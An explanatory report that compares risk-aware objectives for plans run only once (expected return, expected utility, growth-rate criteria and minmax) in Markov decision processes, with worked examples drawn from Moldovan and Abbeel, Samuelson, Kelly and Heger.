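# Risk-aware objectives for plans that get only one run: minmax, exponential utility, percentile and mean minus variance compared

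## Plans that can be carried out only once

Risk-aware planning is the study of how to choose a course of action when chance affects the result and the average result is not all that matters. Planners ordinarily maximise the expected return, which is the average of the possible total rewards weighted by their probabilities. This suits a plan that someone repeats many times, since good and bad luck then roughly cancel, but some plans are carried out only once. A worker saves for retirement once. A pedestrian who misjudges a gap in the traffic may not survive to try again. A traveller makes one trip to a meeting she must not miss, and a route that is fast on average hardly helps her if she arrives a day late.

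*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares four older alternatives to expected return: minmax, exponential utility, percentile optimisation and mean minus variance. Moldovan's Berkeley thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same comparison for settings where restarts are unavailable and a single return matters rather than an average.

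Moldovan and Abbeel used historical flight records to compare routes from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico. They found one route with an expected travel time of 12 hours 21 minutes and another that takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with probability 99%. The first is faster on average but has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. A courier firm that sends a parcel this way every day would probably choose the first route and accept the occasional long delay, but a traveller making the trip once for a meeting has reason to consider that risk more carefully.

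### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, describe one period as follows. The planner observes the state s, which holds all the information relevant to the decision, and chooses an available action a. The system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the planner collects a reward r(s, a, s′). This repeats for h periods, where h is the horizon.

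Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the condition that only the present state matters as a requirement on how the modeller defines the states, rather than as a claim about the world. If the chance of making a connection depends on how late the first flight was, the state has to include that lateness.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may use the whole history of the run or only the present state and the number of steps left. The return, X, is the total reward over one run:

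X = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁

The policy and starting state determine the probability distribution of X, and each criterion compared here is a way of ranking such distributions. Moldovan and Abbeel work with costs, which the planner wants to keep low. A cost is a negative reward, so their results also apply to rewards once the sign is changed.

### The backward recursion for expected return

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest expected return by working backwards from the last step. Richard Bellman did most to popularise the method, in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Shimkin in *Dynamic Programming* (2011). Write Vₜ(s) for the best expected reward still obtainable from state s at step t. At the end nothing is left to collect, so Vₕ(s) = 0. For every earlier step,

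Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

In words: for each action, average the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the action leads, then keep the best action.

A traveller has to change planes once. She can book a tight connection, worth 20 points for the time it saves, or a loose one, worth 0. She makes the tight connection with probability 0.8 and always makes the loose one. If she makes her connection, she gets 60 points. If she misses it, she can wait on standby, which gives her 40 or −20 points with equal probability, or buy a new ticket, which gives her 5 for certain.

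The recursion begins at the hub. Being in time is worth 60. After a missed flight, standby has an expected value of 10 and the new ticket is worth 5, so the best action is standby and that state is worth 10. At the first step, the tight connection has an expected value of 20 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 70, compared with 60 for the loose one. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore to book the tight connection and go on standby after a missed flight.

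Her actual return under this policy is 80 with probability 0.8, 60 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1. The loose connection would have given her 60 every time. The choice at the first step does not take this spread into account, because the recursion passes back a single number for each state, and the gamble at the standby desk has already been reduced to the number 10.

A planner maximising expected return can add up averages one step at a time without working out the distribution of the total, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent. It also follows that the remaining part of a best policy is itself best for the remaining problem. The lecture notes *Overview of MDP Models* explain this intuitively. If a better continuation existed, the planner could swap it in and improve the whole policy, so the original would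 not have been best. For the same reason, a policy needs to depend only on the current state and step, so the traveller's choice at the hub need not depend on how much reward she collected on the way there.

The recursion takes far less computation than enumerating every trajectory. *Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, gives the number of possible trajectories as the number of state-action pairs raised to the power of the horizon. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 40²⁰, or about 10³². The recursion needs on the order of h × |S|² × |A| operations, where h is the horizon and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In this example, that is 8,000. A risk-aware criterion that gives up the additive structure may also lose this saving. Moldovan and Abbeel say that Bellman's principle does not hold for their own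 objective, which links the four criteria through a probability bound.

Expected return also fails to distinguish between two ways of treating delayed rewards. Many planners discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. Puterman and Chan show that this gives the same expected value as leaving the rewards alone and letting the process stop at random, with probability 0.1 at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the two treatments can differ once risk matters. For example, discounting turns a reward of 100, one step away, into a certain 90, while random stopping gives 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The mean is 90 in both cases, but only random stopping makes the outcome uncertain. Returns in this report are undiscounted unless a source's method requires otherwise.

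### The law of large numbers

The usual argument for expected return rests on the law of large numbers: over many independent runs of the same plan, the average return settles near the expected return. If X₁, X₂, … are the returns of independent runs with the same distribution and a finite mean μ, then for every margin ε > 0, however small,

P( | (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n − μ | > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

A plan that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 80 and a variance of 3600. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average of n runs differs from 80 by 30 or more is at most 3600/(900n), or 4/n. This bound is 4% for a hundred runs, but for one run it is 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A single run always returns either 20 more than the mean or 180 less.

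Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns a policy from rewards, usually involves repeated runs. In the episodic tasks in Sutton and Barto's chapter, each episode ends with a reset to a starting state, and the next begins independently of how the last one went. A learner in a simulator does face a long series of runs, but Moldovan and Abbeel list several reasons why a planner might not: the run takes too long to repeat (retirement), failure prevents another attempt (skydiving, crossing the road), or no independent copies of the game exist (the stock market).

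A single run can still average out, though, if the system keeps returning to the same state. The stretches between visits are independent and identically distributed, so a long enough run behaves much like many short ones. Moldovan and Abbeel use this to argue that the total over a long horizon will be close to normally distributed, provided the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the system can get from any state to any other. A delivery robot that does the same round all year might meet this condition, but the pedestrian does not, since an accident ends the run.

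The argument from long-run averages therefore does not apply to a plan that is run only once. Whether expected return is the wrong objective for such a plan is still disputed.

### Chance in the world and ignorance of the model

The probabilities in an MDP describe chance, such as how a fair coin will land. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as whether the coin is fair, is a separate matter. Suppose the 0.1 in the plan above is an estimate from ten past runs, one of which failed. The true probability of failure could easily be 0.03 or 0.25. More records would narrow that range, but if the true probability is 0.1, they would not make the next run any safer.

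Moldovan and Abbeel distinguish percentile optimisation under risk from percentile optimisation under ambiguity about the parameters of the MDP. Their method addresses risk and takes the transition probabilities as given. The thesis divides the subject in the same way, with risk awareness in its second chapter and exploration under uncertain dynamics in its third. Exploration has its own dangers, since most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well, as Moldovan and Abbeel wrote in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*.

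In practice, chance is harder to separate from uncertainty about the model. Moldovan and Abbeel estimated the flight probabilities from on-time statistics for February 2011. They pooled flights on the same route with departures within 15 minutes of each other, and dropped any group with fewer than seven recorded flights. A group could therefore have only seven flights, and a raw frequency from seven flights can't fall between zero and one in seven. The 8% chance of a 22-hour journey thus depends on an estimate, and a wrong model can mislead a cautious planner as well as a bold one. To compare the criteria, it is simplest to treat the probabilities as exact at first.

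### Four plans

A risk-neutral planner judges a policy by its expected return alone. Puterman and Chan give the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an even chance of 200 dollars or nothing, where such a planner is indifferent. They add that most of the literature on MDPs assumes risk neutrality. People often are not risk-neutral. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) compare a sure 50 with a 5% chance of 1000, which has the same mean, and say that most people prefer the sure 50.

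Choosing between plans with equal means is easy, because the safer plan gives up no expected return, but the choice is harder when the safer plan has a lower mean. The four plans below have exact probabilities and different means, and serve as the example for all the criteria. Each could be a single bet or a long policy; only the distribution of its return matters for now.

| Plan | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Lowest return |
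|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 0.9; −100 with probability 0.1 | 80 | 3600 | −100 |
| B | 50 for certain | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 75 with probability 0.96; −400 with probability 0.04 | 56 | 8664 | −400 |
| D | 45 or 95, each with probability 0.5 | 70 | 625 | 45 |

A planner who maximises expected return chooses A. A planner who uses minmax chooses the plan with the highest worst possible return, which is B, even though D returns at most 5 points less than B and half the time returns 45 points more.

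The percentile criterion maximises the return at a chosen low percentile of the distribution. At the 5th percentile it selects C, the plan with the largest variance and by far the worst possible loss. C's loss of 400 has a probability of 4%, so it falls just below the 5th percentile and does not affect the choice.

D ranks first under both remaining criteria, exponential utility and mean minus variance. Exponential utility maximises the expectation of −exp(−βX), where a larger β means more aversion to risk; here β = 0.02. Mean minus variance maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.01. The agreement depends on these weights, since with a small enough λ, A again ranks first under mean minus variance.

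## Is expected return the right objective for a single run?

### The argument from averaging

The case for expected return is very strong over many independent runs. A single run of plan A, which fails with probability 0.1, has a mean return of 80 and a standard deviation of 60. The average of 100 independent runs has the same mean but a standard deviation of 60/√100 = 6. Plan B returns 50 for certain. The average for A falls below that only if at least 26 of the 100 runs fail, which has a probability of about 4 in a million, but in a single run A returns less than B with probability 0.1.

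The argument also works when no plan recurs. Suppose a planner faces 100 different plans, once each, with independent returns of similar size that add up. The mean of the total grows in proportion to the number of plans, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so taking the highest expected return every time is still very likely to give the higher total. This is why it can make sense to refuse insurance on a cheap phone, even for someone who will buy that phone only once. She will make many other small decisions, and their good and bad luck will roughly cancel. Whether a plan's risk averages out therefore depends on what else the planner has at stake.

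Results stop averaging out across plans when one plan outweighs all the others, as retirement savings often do, when the same event can spoil many plans, or when one failure rules out any later plans. Expected return then needs some other justification.

### Expected utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a justification for maximising an expectation in a single choice, based on conditions on a planner's preferences between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the four conditions, or axioms, for gambles over whole histories of a run. P ≽ Q means that the planner likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, and pP + (1 − p)R is the gamble that gives P with probability p and R otherwise.

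- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P, or both.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Independence: P ≽ Q exactly when pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R, for every R and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if P ≽ Q ≽ R, there is some p for which the planner is indifferent between Q and pP + (1 − p)R.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the planner always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

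None of the axioms requires a choice to be repeated, so a planner who accepts them should maximise the expected value of u even in a choice she will make only once. The theorem does not specify how u depends on the return. Maximising expected return is the special case where u is a straight line, and the assumption to question for a single run is therefore that every extra point of return is worth the same.

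Continuity lets us measure u. If we set u(100) = 1 and u(−100) = 0, then u(50) is the probability p at which the planner finds a chance p of getting 100, with −100 otherwise, exactly as good as 50 for certain. If u were a straight line, p would be 0.75. If she answers 0.95, she prefers plan B, because plan A gives only a 0.9 chance of 100. Her utility function is then concave, meaning it rises more steeply at low returns than at high ones. Exponential utility is one of many concave functions.

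Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the expected utility of the return, E[u(X)], from the utility of the expected return, u(E[X]). They argue that only E[u(X)] suits a policy that someone will carry out once, such as a patient's single course of treatment or a government's decision on where to build a wind farm. Suppose u(x) = √x and the choice is between a sure 36 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble's expected return is 50, so u(E[X]) ranks it higher, with √50 ≈ 7.1 against √36 = 6. E[u(X)] ranks the sure 36 higher, because the gamble's expected utility is only (√100 + √0)/2 = 5. With a single kind of reward and an increasing u, u(E[X]) ranks plans exactly as E[X] does, so it adds no caution.

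The expected-utility argument depends on its axioms, and independence has attracted the most doubt. Bowling and colleagues defend it with an example: someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted one that yields a banana or chocolate. They also show how a common kind of goal violates it. Suppose a planner wants the most speed subject to a limit on average fuel use. She prefers a slow plan within the limit to a fast one that exceeds it. If she mixes each plan half and half with a very frugal one, both mixtures may satisfy the limit. She would then prefer the mixture containing the fast plan, which reverses her original preference and violates independence.

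Completeness is also open to question, because a planner may have no view on how to compare very different goods. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who encodes all goals as reward has ruled out incomparable values. Minmax conflicts with continuity. If a mixture leaves any chance of the worst outcome, minmax ranks it no higher than that outcome, so no break-even probability exists. A planner who wants such a criterion has to say which axiom she gives up.

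### Samuelson's bet

According to the averaging argument, a bet too risky to take once may be worth taking a hundred times. The economist Paul Samuelson disputed this in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). At lunch, he had offered some colleagues a bet on one coin toss: they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but he said he would accept if Samuelson promised him 100 such bets.

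The colleague's offer looks sensible because a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. He would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson's proof works backwards from the last toss. Let W be the colleague's wealth, and suppose he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that he could reach along the way:

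½ u(W + 200) + ½ u(W − 100) < u(W)

Whatever his wealth after 99 bets, by this assumption he would rather stop than take the hundredth. He therefore prefers a series of 99 bets to one of 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the whole series.

The proof assumes that he would refuse the bet at every wealth level from almost $10,000 below his present wealth to almost $20,000 above it. Some utility functions have this property, including exponential utility with β above about 0.0048 per dollar, but many do not. For example, someone with logarithmic utility refuses the bet only if she owns less than $200.

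The colleague's own explanation does not fit the assumption well either. Suppose that a dollar lost from his starting wealth hurts him 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained pleases him. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. Once he is $100 ahead, he would accept a single toss because it cannot take him below his starting point. He also accepts the series of 100, because it will almost never leave him below that point. His two answers are consistent with maximising expected utility, and the proof does not apply to him.

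Samuelson was right that repetition by itself does not remove risk. It shrinks the spread of the average but widens the spread of the total. In his example, the standard deviation of the total rises from $150 to $1,500, and the worst possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Even with many runs, the case for expected return therefore assumes that utility is nearly linear over the range of likely totals.

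### Changing the rewards instead

If the problem is the utility function, a planner could keep expected return as the objective and build her caution into the rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that something like this is possible. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward.

If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the method always works for a planner who satisfies the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each new event as the change in utility that it brings. When utility depends only on the total return, and C is the reward collected so far, an event worth r pays

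u(C + r) − u(C)

These rewards add up to u(X) − u(0), where X is the return, so maximising their expected sum maximises expected utility. With u(x) = √x, the first 100 points add 10 to the sum and the next 100 add only about 4.1.

An ordinary reward function cannot do this, because it depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues show that such rewards need a fifth axiom. Suppose one of two histories will occur, with equal probability. In its undiscounted form, the axiom requires the planner to be indifferent about which history any given event is added to. Let the event be worth 100 points and the histories 0 and 100 points. Adding the event to the poorer history guarantees 100 points, while adding it to the richer one gives 0 or 200 with equal probability. A risk-averse planner prefers the guaranteed 100, so she violates the axiom.

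Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for infinite runs with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns must satisfy G₁ = a + bG₂ with b > 0. New per-step rewards therefore cannot produce a return that is a curved function of the original, so they cannot express exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility, the usual ways to model risk aversion.

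The fixed discount factor matters for exponential utility. With u(x) = 1 − exp(−βx), which ranks plans just as −exp(−βx) does, a short calculation gives

u(r + x) = u(r) + exp(−βr) u(x)

A planner could therefore use u(r) as the per-step reward and exp(−βr) as a discount that varies with the reward just received. When rewards are not negative, this fits the wider class of objectives that Bowling and colleagues allow, because their discount may vary between events. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not cover such discounts.

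The intuition behind the theorem is that under most curved utilities, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the planner has already collected. Hayes and colleagues give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash who had a guaranteed salary and a profit-based bonus. A banker who had already made a loss could still earn a bonus only by taking larger risks. With ordinary per-step rewards, there is always a best policy that ignores the past. Bowling and colleagues show that this can fail when variance is penalized. In their example, a planner first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty weight λ is above 2, her best choice is the opposite of what she received, since the total is then always 1, so she has to remember what she received.

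This limit is narrower than it first appears, because Skalse and Abate require the new rewards to rank all policies correctly. They show that some reward function can always make one particular policy come out best if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This helps little if the planner has to find the best policy first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether per-step rewards can express a given task and construct those rewards when they exist.

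Skalse and Abate's theorem also counts trajectories that may be impossible in a given environment. If the states form a tree, each state determines the path that led to it, so rewards can express any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the rewards would stop working in a different one. These are good reasons in reinforcement learning, where the learner usually lacks a model, but a planner with a complete model can more easily accept both limitations.

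The planner can also avoid building a full tree by adding the collected reward C to the state and replacing each reward r with u(C + r) − u(C). Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this added quantity the "stock" and study which objectives it makes available. With the stock, redesigned rewards can reproduce an objective if it is an expected utility and, where there is discounting, if rescaling the return by the discount does not change the ranking. Ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimise some other objectives even with the stock, but methods that track the whole distribution of returns can. A planner can therefore optimise expected utility with the same methods used for expected return, but needs a larger state.

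### The growth rate of a single long run

Other researchers reject expected return without starting from preferences. They argue that a planner who makes one long run should maximise its growth over time, because an average over many imaginary runs may not resemble any likely run.

The idea goes back to John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. The physicist Ole Peters made it the basis of what he calls ergodicity economics. His standard example is a coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over a long run about half the tosses come up tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

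Starting from a wealth of 1, the mean after 100 rounds is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 and the median is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The mean is more than 20,000 times the median, whereas in plan A the mean of 80 is close to the usual return of 100. A player comes out ahead only with at least 56 heads, which has a probability of about 14%. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one run in 62,000 that has at least 71 heads.

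Kelly's rule is to stake a fixed fraction F of current wealth and choose F to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin, that means maximising

½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

Wealth typically grows fastest at F = 0.25, by about 0.6% a round. Maximising expected wealth would mean staking everything every round, because mean wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F, which is highest at F = 1.

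Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, brought this argument into reinforcement learning. They call rewards ergodic when the average reward over time in one endless run equals the expected reward at each step:

E[r(t)] = lim (1/T) [r(1) + … + r(T)] as T → ∞, with probability 1

For the coin toss, the reward in each round is the change in wealth. Its expected value grows exponentially, while its average over time tends to zero. But *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two averages agree in the long run whenever a finite Markov chain settles into one recurring group of states without a fixed cycle, and the reward depends only on the action and on the states before and after it. A planner in such an environment reaches the same long-run conclusions with either average. The theorem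 also corrects an example in the 2023 paper, a process that switches at random between a state with a reward of +1 and one with a reward of −1. That paper treated the rewards as non-ergodic because the variance of their total grows without limit, but their average per step tends to zero.

The views can give different results when rewards compound, when the environment keeps changing, or when a run can get stuck in one of several separate groups of states. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the danger of permanent loss with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but a crowd on the way destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, yet a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing more.

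This example shows a problem with averages per trip, but not with expected return over the whole run. If the planner includes the robot's destruction as a state, the safe route has the higher expected total for any series of 23 trips or more. The best risk-neutral policy does even better by taking the safe route until 11 trips remain and then switching to the direct one, because the robot has little future income left to lose. The coin toss is a harder case for expected return, since a planner who maximises expected wealth over the full horizon still stakes everything on every toss.

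### Experiments with growth-rate objectives

Baumann and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm on the coin toss: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps from sampled experience. In each round the agent chose the fraction F of its wealth to stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting from a wealth of 100. They then repeated the training with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, and once more with a transformation learned from data.

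| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The medians strongly support their claim about typical runs. Always staking exactly a quarter gives a median of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds, so the trained agents had probably not found Kelly's fraction exactly.

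The means are much weaker evidence because rare, enormous wins dominate them in this game. Staking a quarter every time has a true mean of about 25 million, but the mean of 100 runs would almost never come close to that. When Baumann and colleagues ran the policy trained on wealth another million times, its mean was about 48,010, higher than the 15,883 for the policy trained on log wealth, although in the first runs it had seemed to fail even at maximizing mean wealth. That comparison is uneven too, since the 15,883 comes from only 100 runs.

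The learned transformation matters because most problems do not come with a known formula for growth. Baumann and colleagues estimate how the variance v(R) of the next change depends on the present return R, and then rescale returns so that this variance stays constant:

h(R) = ∫ dR / √v(R)

In the coin toss with everything staked, the next change has a standard deviation of 0.45R. The integral is then ln(R)/0.45, which is the logarithm again up to a constant factor. With a risk-averse exponential transformation of wealth, the agent learned to stake nothing, which avoided ruin but gave up all growth.

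They then tested two standard control tasks with REINFORCE, a simpler learning algorithm, and changed the physical model between training and testing. In one task, a cart balances a pole, and they doubled the pole's length from 0.5 to 1. The transformed version did slightly better than the standard one. In the other, a jointed arm reaches for a point, and they lengthened one link from 1 to 1.5. The transformed version still worked, while the standard one scored close to the minimum. This is early evidence, with only five runs per method, and it concerns robustness to a changed model rather than growth in a single run.

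The method needs a complete series of returns before it can learn the transformation. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this step by maximising a weighted mixture of the expected return and an estimate of the growth rate. Their theory starts from rewards that multiply continuously at random, where the typical growth rate is the drift minus half the squared volatility, μ − σ²/2. For general rewards, they estimate growth by adding up the last N rewards, taking the Nth root of the sum's absolute value and restoring the sign. They report better results than conventional methods in simulations. But the estimate is clearly justified only when growth is multiplicative, and a planner still has to choose how much weight to give it.

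### The economists' criticism

Economists objected to Kelly's rule as a general principle long before it reached reinforcement learning. Samuelson argued in 1971 that a policy which almost certainly ends up ahead of another need not have the higher expected utility. In the coin toss, for example, a planner who maximises the expected square root of her wealth should stake F = 0.5 every round, however many rounds there are. One head and one tail then multiply her wealth by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so her typical wealth does not grow, while a Kelly bettor's does. In a long enough game the Kelly bettor almost certainly overtakes her. Her choices still satisfy all four axioms, and she accepts being overtaken because she values the small chance of a very large gain more than the Kelly bettor does.

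Doctor, Wakker and Wang made a related objection to Peters in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020), arguing that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory's axioms support this, since they concern single choices, not averages over time. In the coin toss, maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic u, so expected utility already allows the choice that Peters recommends.

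Proponents of the growth-rate approach reply that expected utility is too permissive, because it allows almost any utility function u and relies on psychology to determine the right one. Baumann and colleagues argue that the way rewards accumulate determines the transformation, which is logarithmic for multiplicative growth and linear for additive growth. They cite experiments in which this account predicted people's choices better than standard theories did. They also point out that their account can guide a machine, which has no psychology from which to derive u.

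This is an advantage for someone who wants long-term growth and is unsure of her own attitude to risk. It does not show that the square-root planner is making a mistake, because the environment determines how fast her wealth will grow but not how much she should care about rare large gains. The growth-rate argument is useful to a planner who already cares about the typical outcome of a long run.

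The growth-rate argument for logarithmic utility also requires a long run. Someone who stakes everything on the coin each time still comes out ahead with a probability of 38% after 10 rounds, compared with 14% after 100 and about 1 in 7,000 after 1,000. With one toss, staking a quarter of 100 leaves 112.50 or 90, and staking all of it leaves 150 or 60. One toss is too few for the difference in long-run growth rates to appear. A planner who still uses the logarithm for a single short run is choosing one utility function, and she needs to defend it as she would any other. If her return adds to her wealth, logarithmic utility favours plan A over plan B when she already has 1,000, but it favours B when she has only 110, because a failure of A would leave her with 10.

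## Minmax: judging a plan by its worst outcome

Plan B guarantees the planner 50 points on every run, even if she gets only one, and whatever her utility function. Minmax compares policies by the return they guarantee and chooses the one with the highest worst return. The name comes from problems stated in costs, where the planner minimises the maximum cost. With rewards, she maximises the minimum, so some authors call the rule maximin.

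### The case for a guarantee

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s for decisions where some probabilities are unknown. In his problem, a statistician has to act on a sample without knowing which distribution produced it. If she has no basis for saying how likely each candidate distribution is, she cannot calculate one overall expected loss. She can still calculate the expected loss under each candidate and choose the decision rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald averaged over random variation in the sample and took the worst case only over the unknown distribution. Minmax planning usually goes further and takes the worst case over chance events as well.

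*Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2012) describes minmax as a game against nature. The planner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the outcome that hurts her most. The planner needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) notes that the probability of a trajectory matters only in whether it is zero. This is an advantage when there are few records. A traveller with records of only seven past flights cannot tell whether her chance of missing a connection is 2% or 5%, but she knows that she could miss it and can find out what would happen then.

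Matthias Heger made the case for minmax in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), when reinforcement learning researchers almost always minimised expected discounted cost. He argued that expected value is an unreliable and sometimes "treacherous" basis for a decision, and complained that most people in his field had ignored the many alternatives decision theorists had proposed.

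### The worst successor in place of the average

The backward recursion for minmax looks much like the one for expected return. With Vₜ(s) now the best return that the planner can guarantee from state s at step t, and Vₕ(s) = 0,

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ min [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ], with the minimum over every s′ that has p(s′ | s, a) > 0

If the traveller with the tight connection misses her flight, standby yields 40 or −20 and a new ticket yields 5. The worst outcomes are −20 and 5, so under minmax she buys the ticket, and missing the flight is worth 5. Catching it is worth 60. At the first step, the tight connection therefore guarantees 20 + min(60, 5) = 25, while the loose one guarantees 60. Minmax chooses the loose connection, whereas expected return favoured the tight one, with standby if she missed the flight.

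The recursion works because adding the same reward to several totals does not change which of them is lowest. The planner can therefore pass back one number per state, as she does with averages, and the amount of computation is about the same. Her policy needs to depend only on the current state and step.

Minmax can be easier to plan for than expected return when the planner cannot observe the state directly. For expected return, she has to track a probability for each state she might be in, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. Coraluppi and Marcus's minmax method tracks only the worst total she could have accumulated on the way to each state. That leaves finitely many cases, though their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 3 states, 2 actions and 2 possible observations, the method's bound is 7 × 4ᵏ cases after k steps, or about 7 million after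 ten.

### Heger's learning rule

The recursion assumes that the planner knows which successors are possible. Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, finds out by trial. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that it can guarantee by taking action a in state s. After each step it receives a reward r, arrives in s′ and makes the update that Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes in terms of rewards:

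Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) }

Here γ is the discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new sample, and someone has to choose a learning rate that sets how far. Heger's rule needs no learning rate because it keeps the worst sample. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 100 for standby. A first payment of 40 lowers the estimate to 40, and a later −20 lowers it to −20, where it stays however often standby pays 40 afterwards.

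Heger showed that Q̂-learning finds policies that minimise the worst-case total discounted cost. The estimates must start too high because the update rule can never raise them. An update then cannot take an estimate below its true value, because the sampled outcome is possible and the estimates for the next state are still at or above their true values. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, every possible successor eventually occurs, and the estimates fall to the true values.

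Q̂-learning can take a long time to find the worst outcome. If an action leads to disaster once in a thousand tries, there is a 37% chance that the learner won't have seen the disaster after a thousand tries, and until it does, its guarantee is false. The learner also has to suffer the disaster to learn about it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) raises the same objection to random exploration in general, which can label a state as harmful only after visiting it. For a plan that gets only one run, Q̂-learning therefore needs a simulator or past records. A single faulty sensor reading would also permanently lower an estimate.

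In large problems the learner has to approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and then it may not converge to the right ones. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends to minmax an existing analysis of how much performance is lost as a result. If every state's estimated value is within ε of the truth, and a planner with a correct model looks one step ahead using these estimates, her guaranteed return is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. The bound is the same as for expected return, because taking a minimum, like taking an average, never enlarges an error. With γ = 0.9 and errors of 1 point, her guaranteed return could be up to 18 points below the best possible.

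### What minmax ignores

Minmax ranks the four plans in the order B, D, A, C. The ranking would not change if D returned 95 rather than 45 in 999 runs out of 1,000. Nor would it change if A failed once in a billion runs instead of once in ten, although A's expected return would then be almost exactly 100. A's value under minmax would rise from −100 to 100 only if the probability of failure were exactly zero.

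Having to choose which outcomes to list weakens the claim that minmax needs no probabilities. Almost anything can happen to a traveller, so whoever writes the list has to leave some outcomes out, presumably because they are too unlikely to matter. Past records don't settle which outcomes to include, because the longest delay on record is not the longest possible, and adding more records can only increase it.

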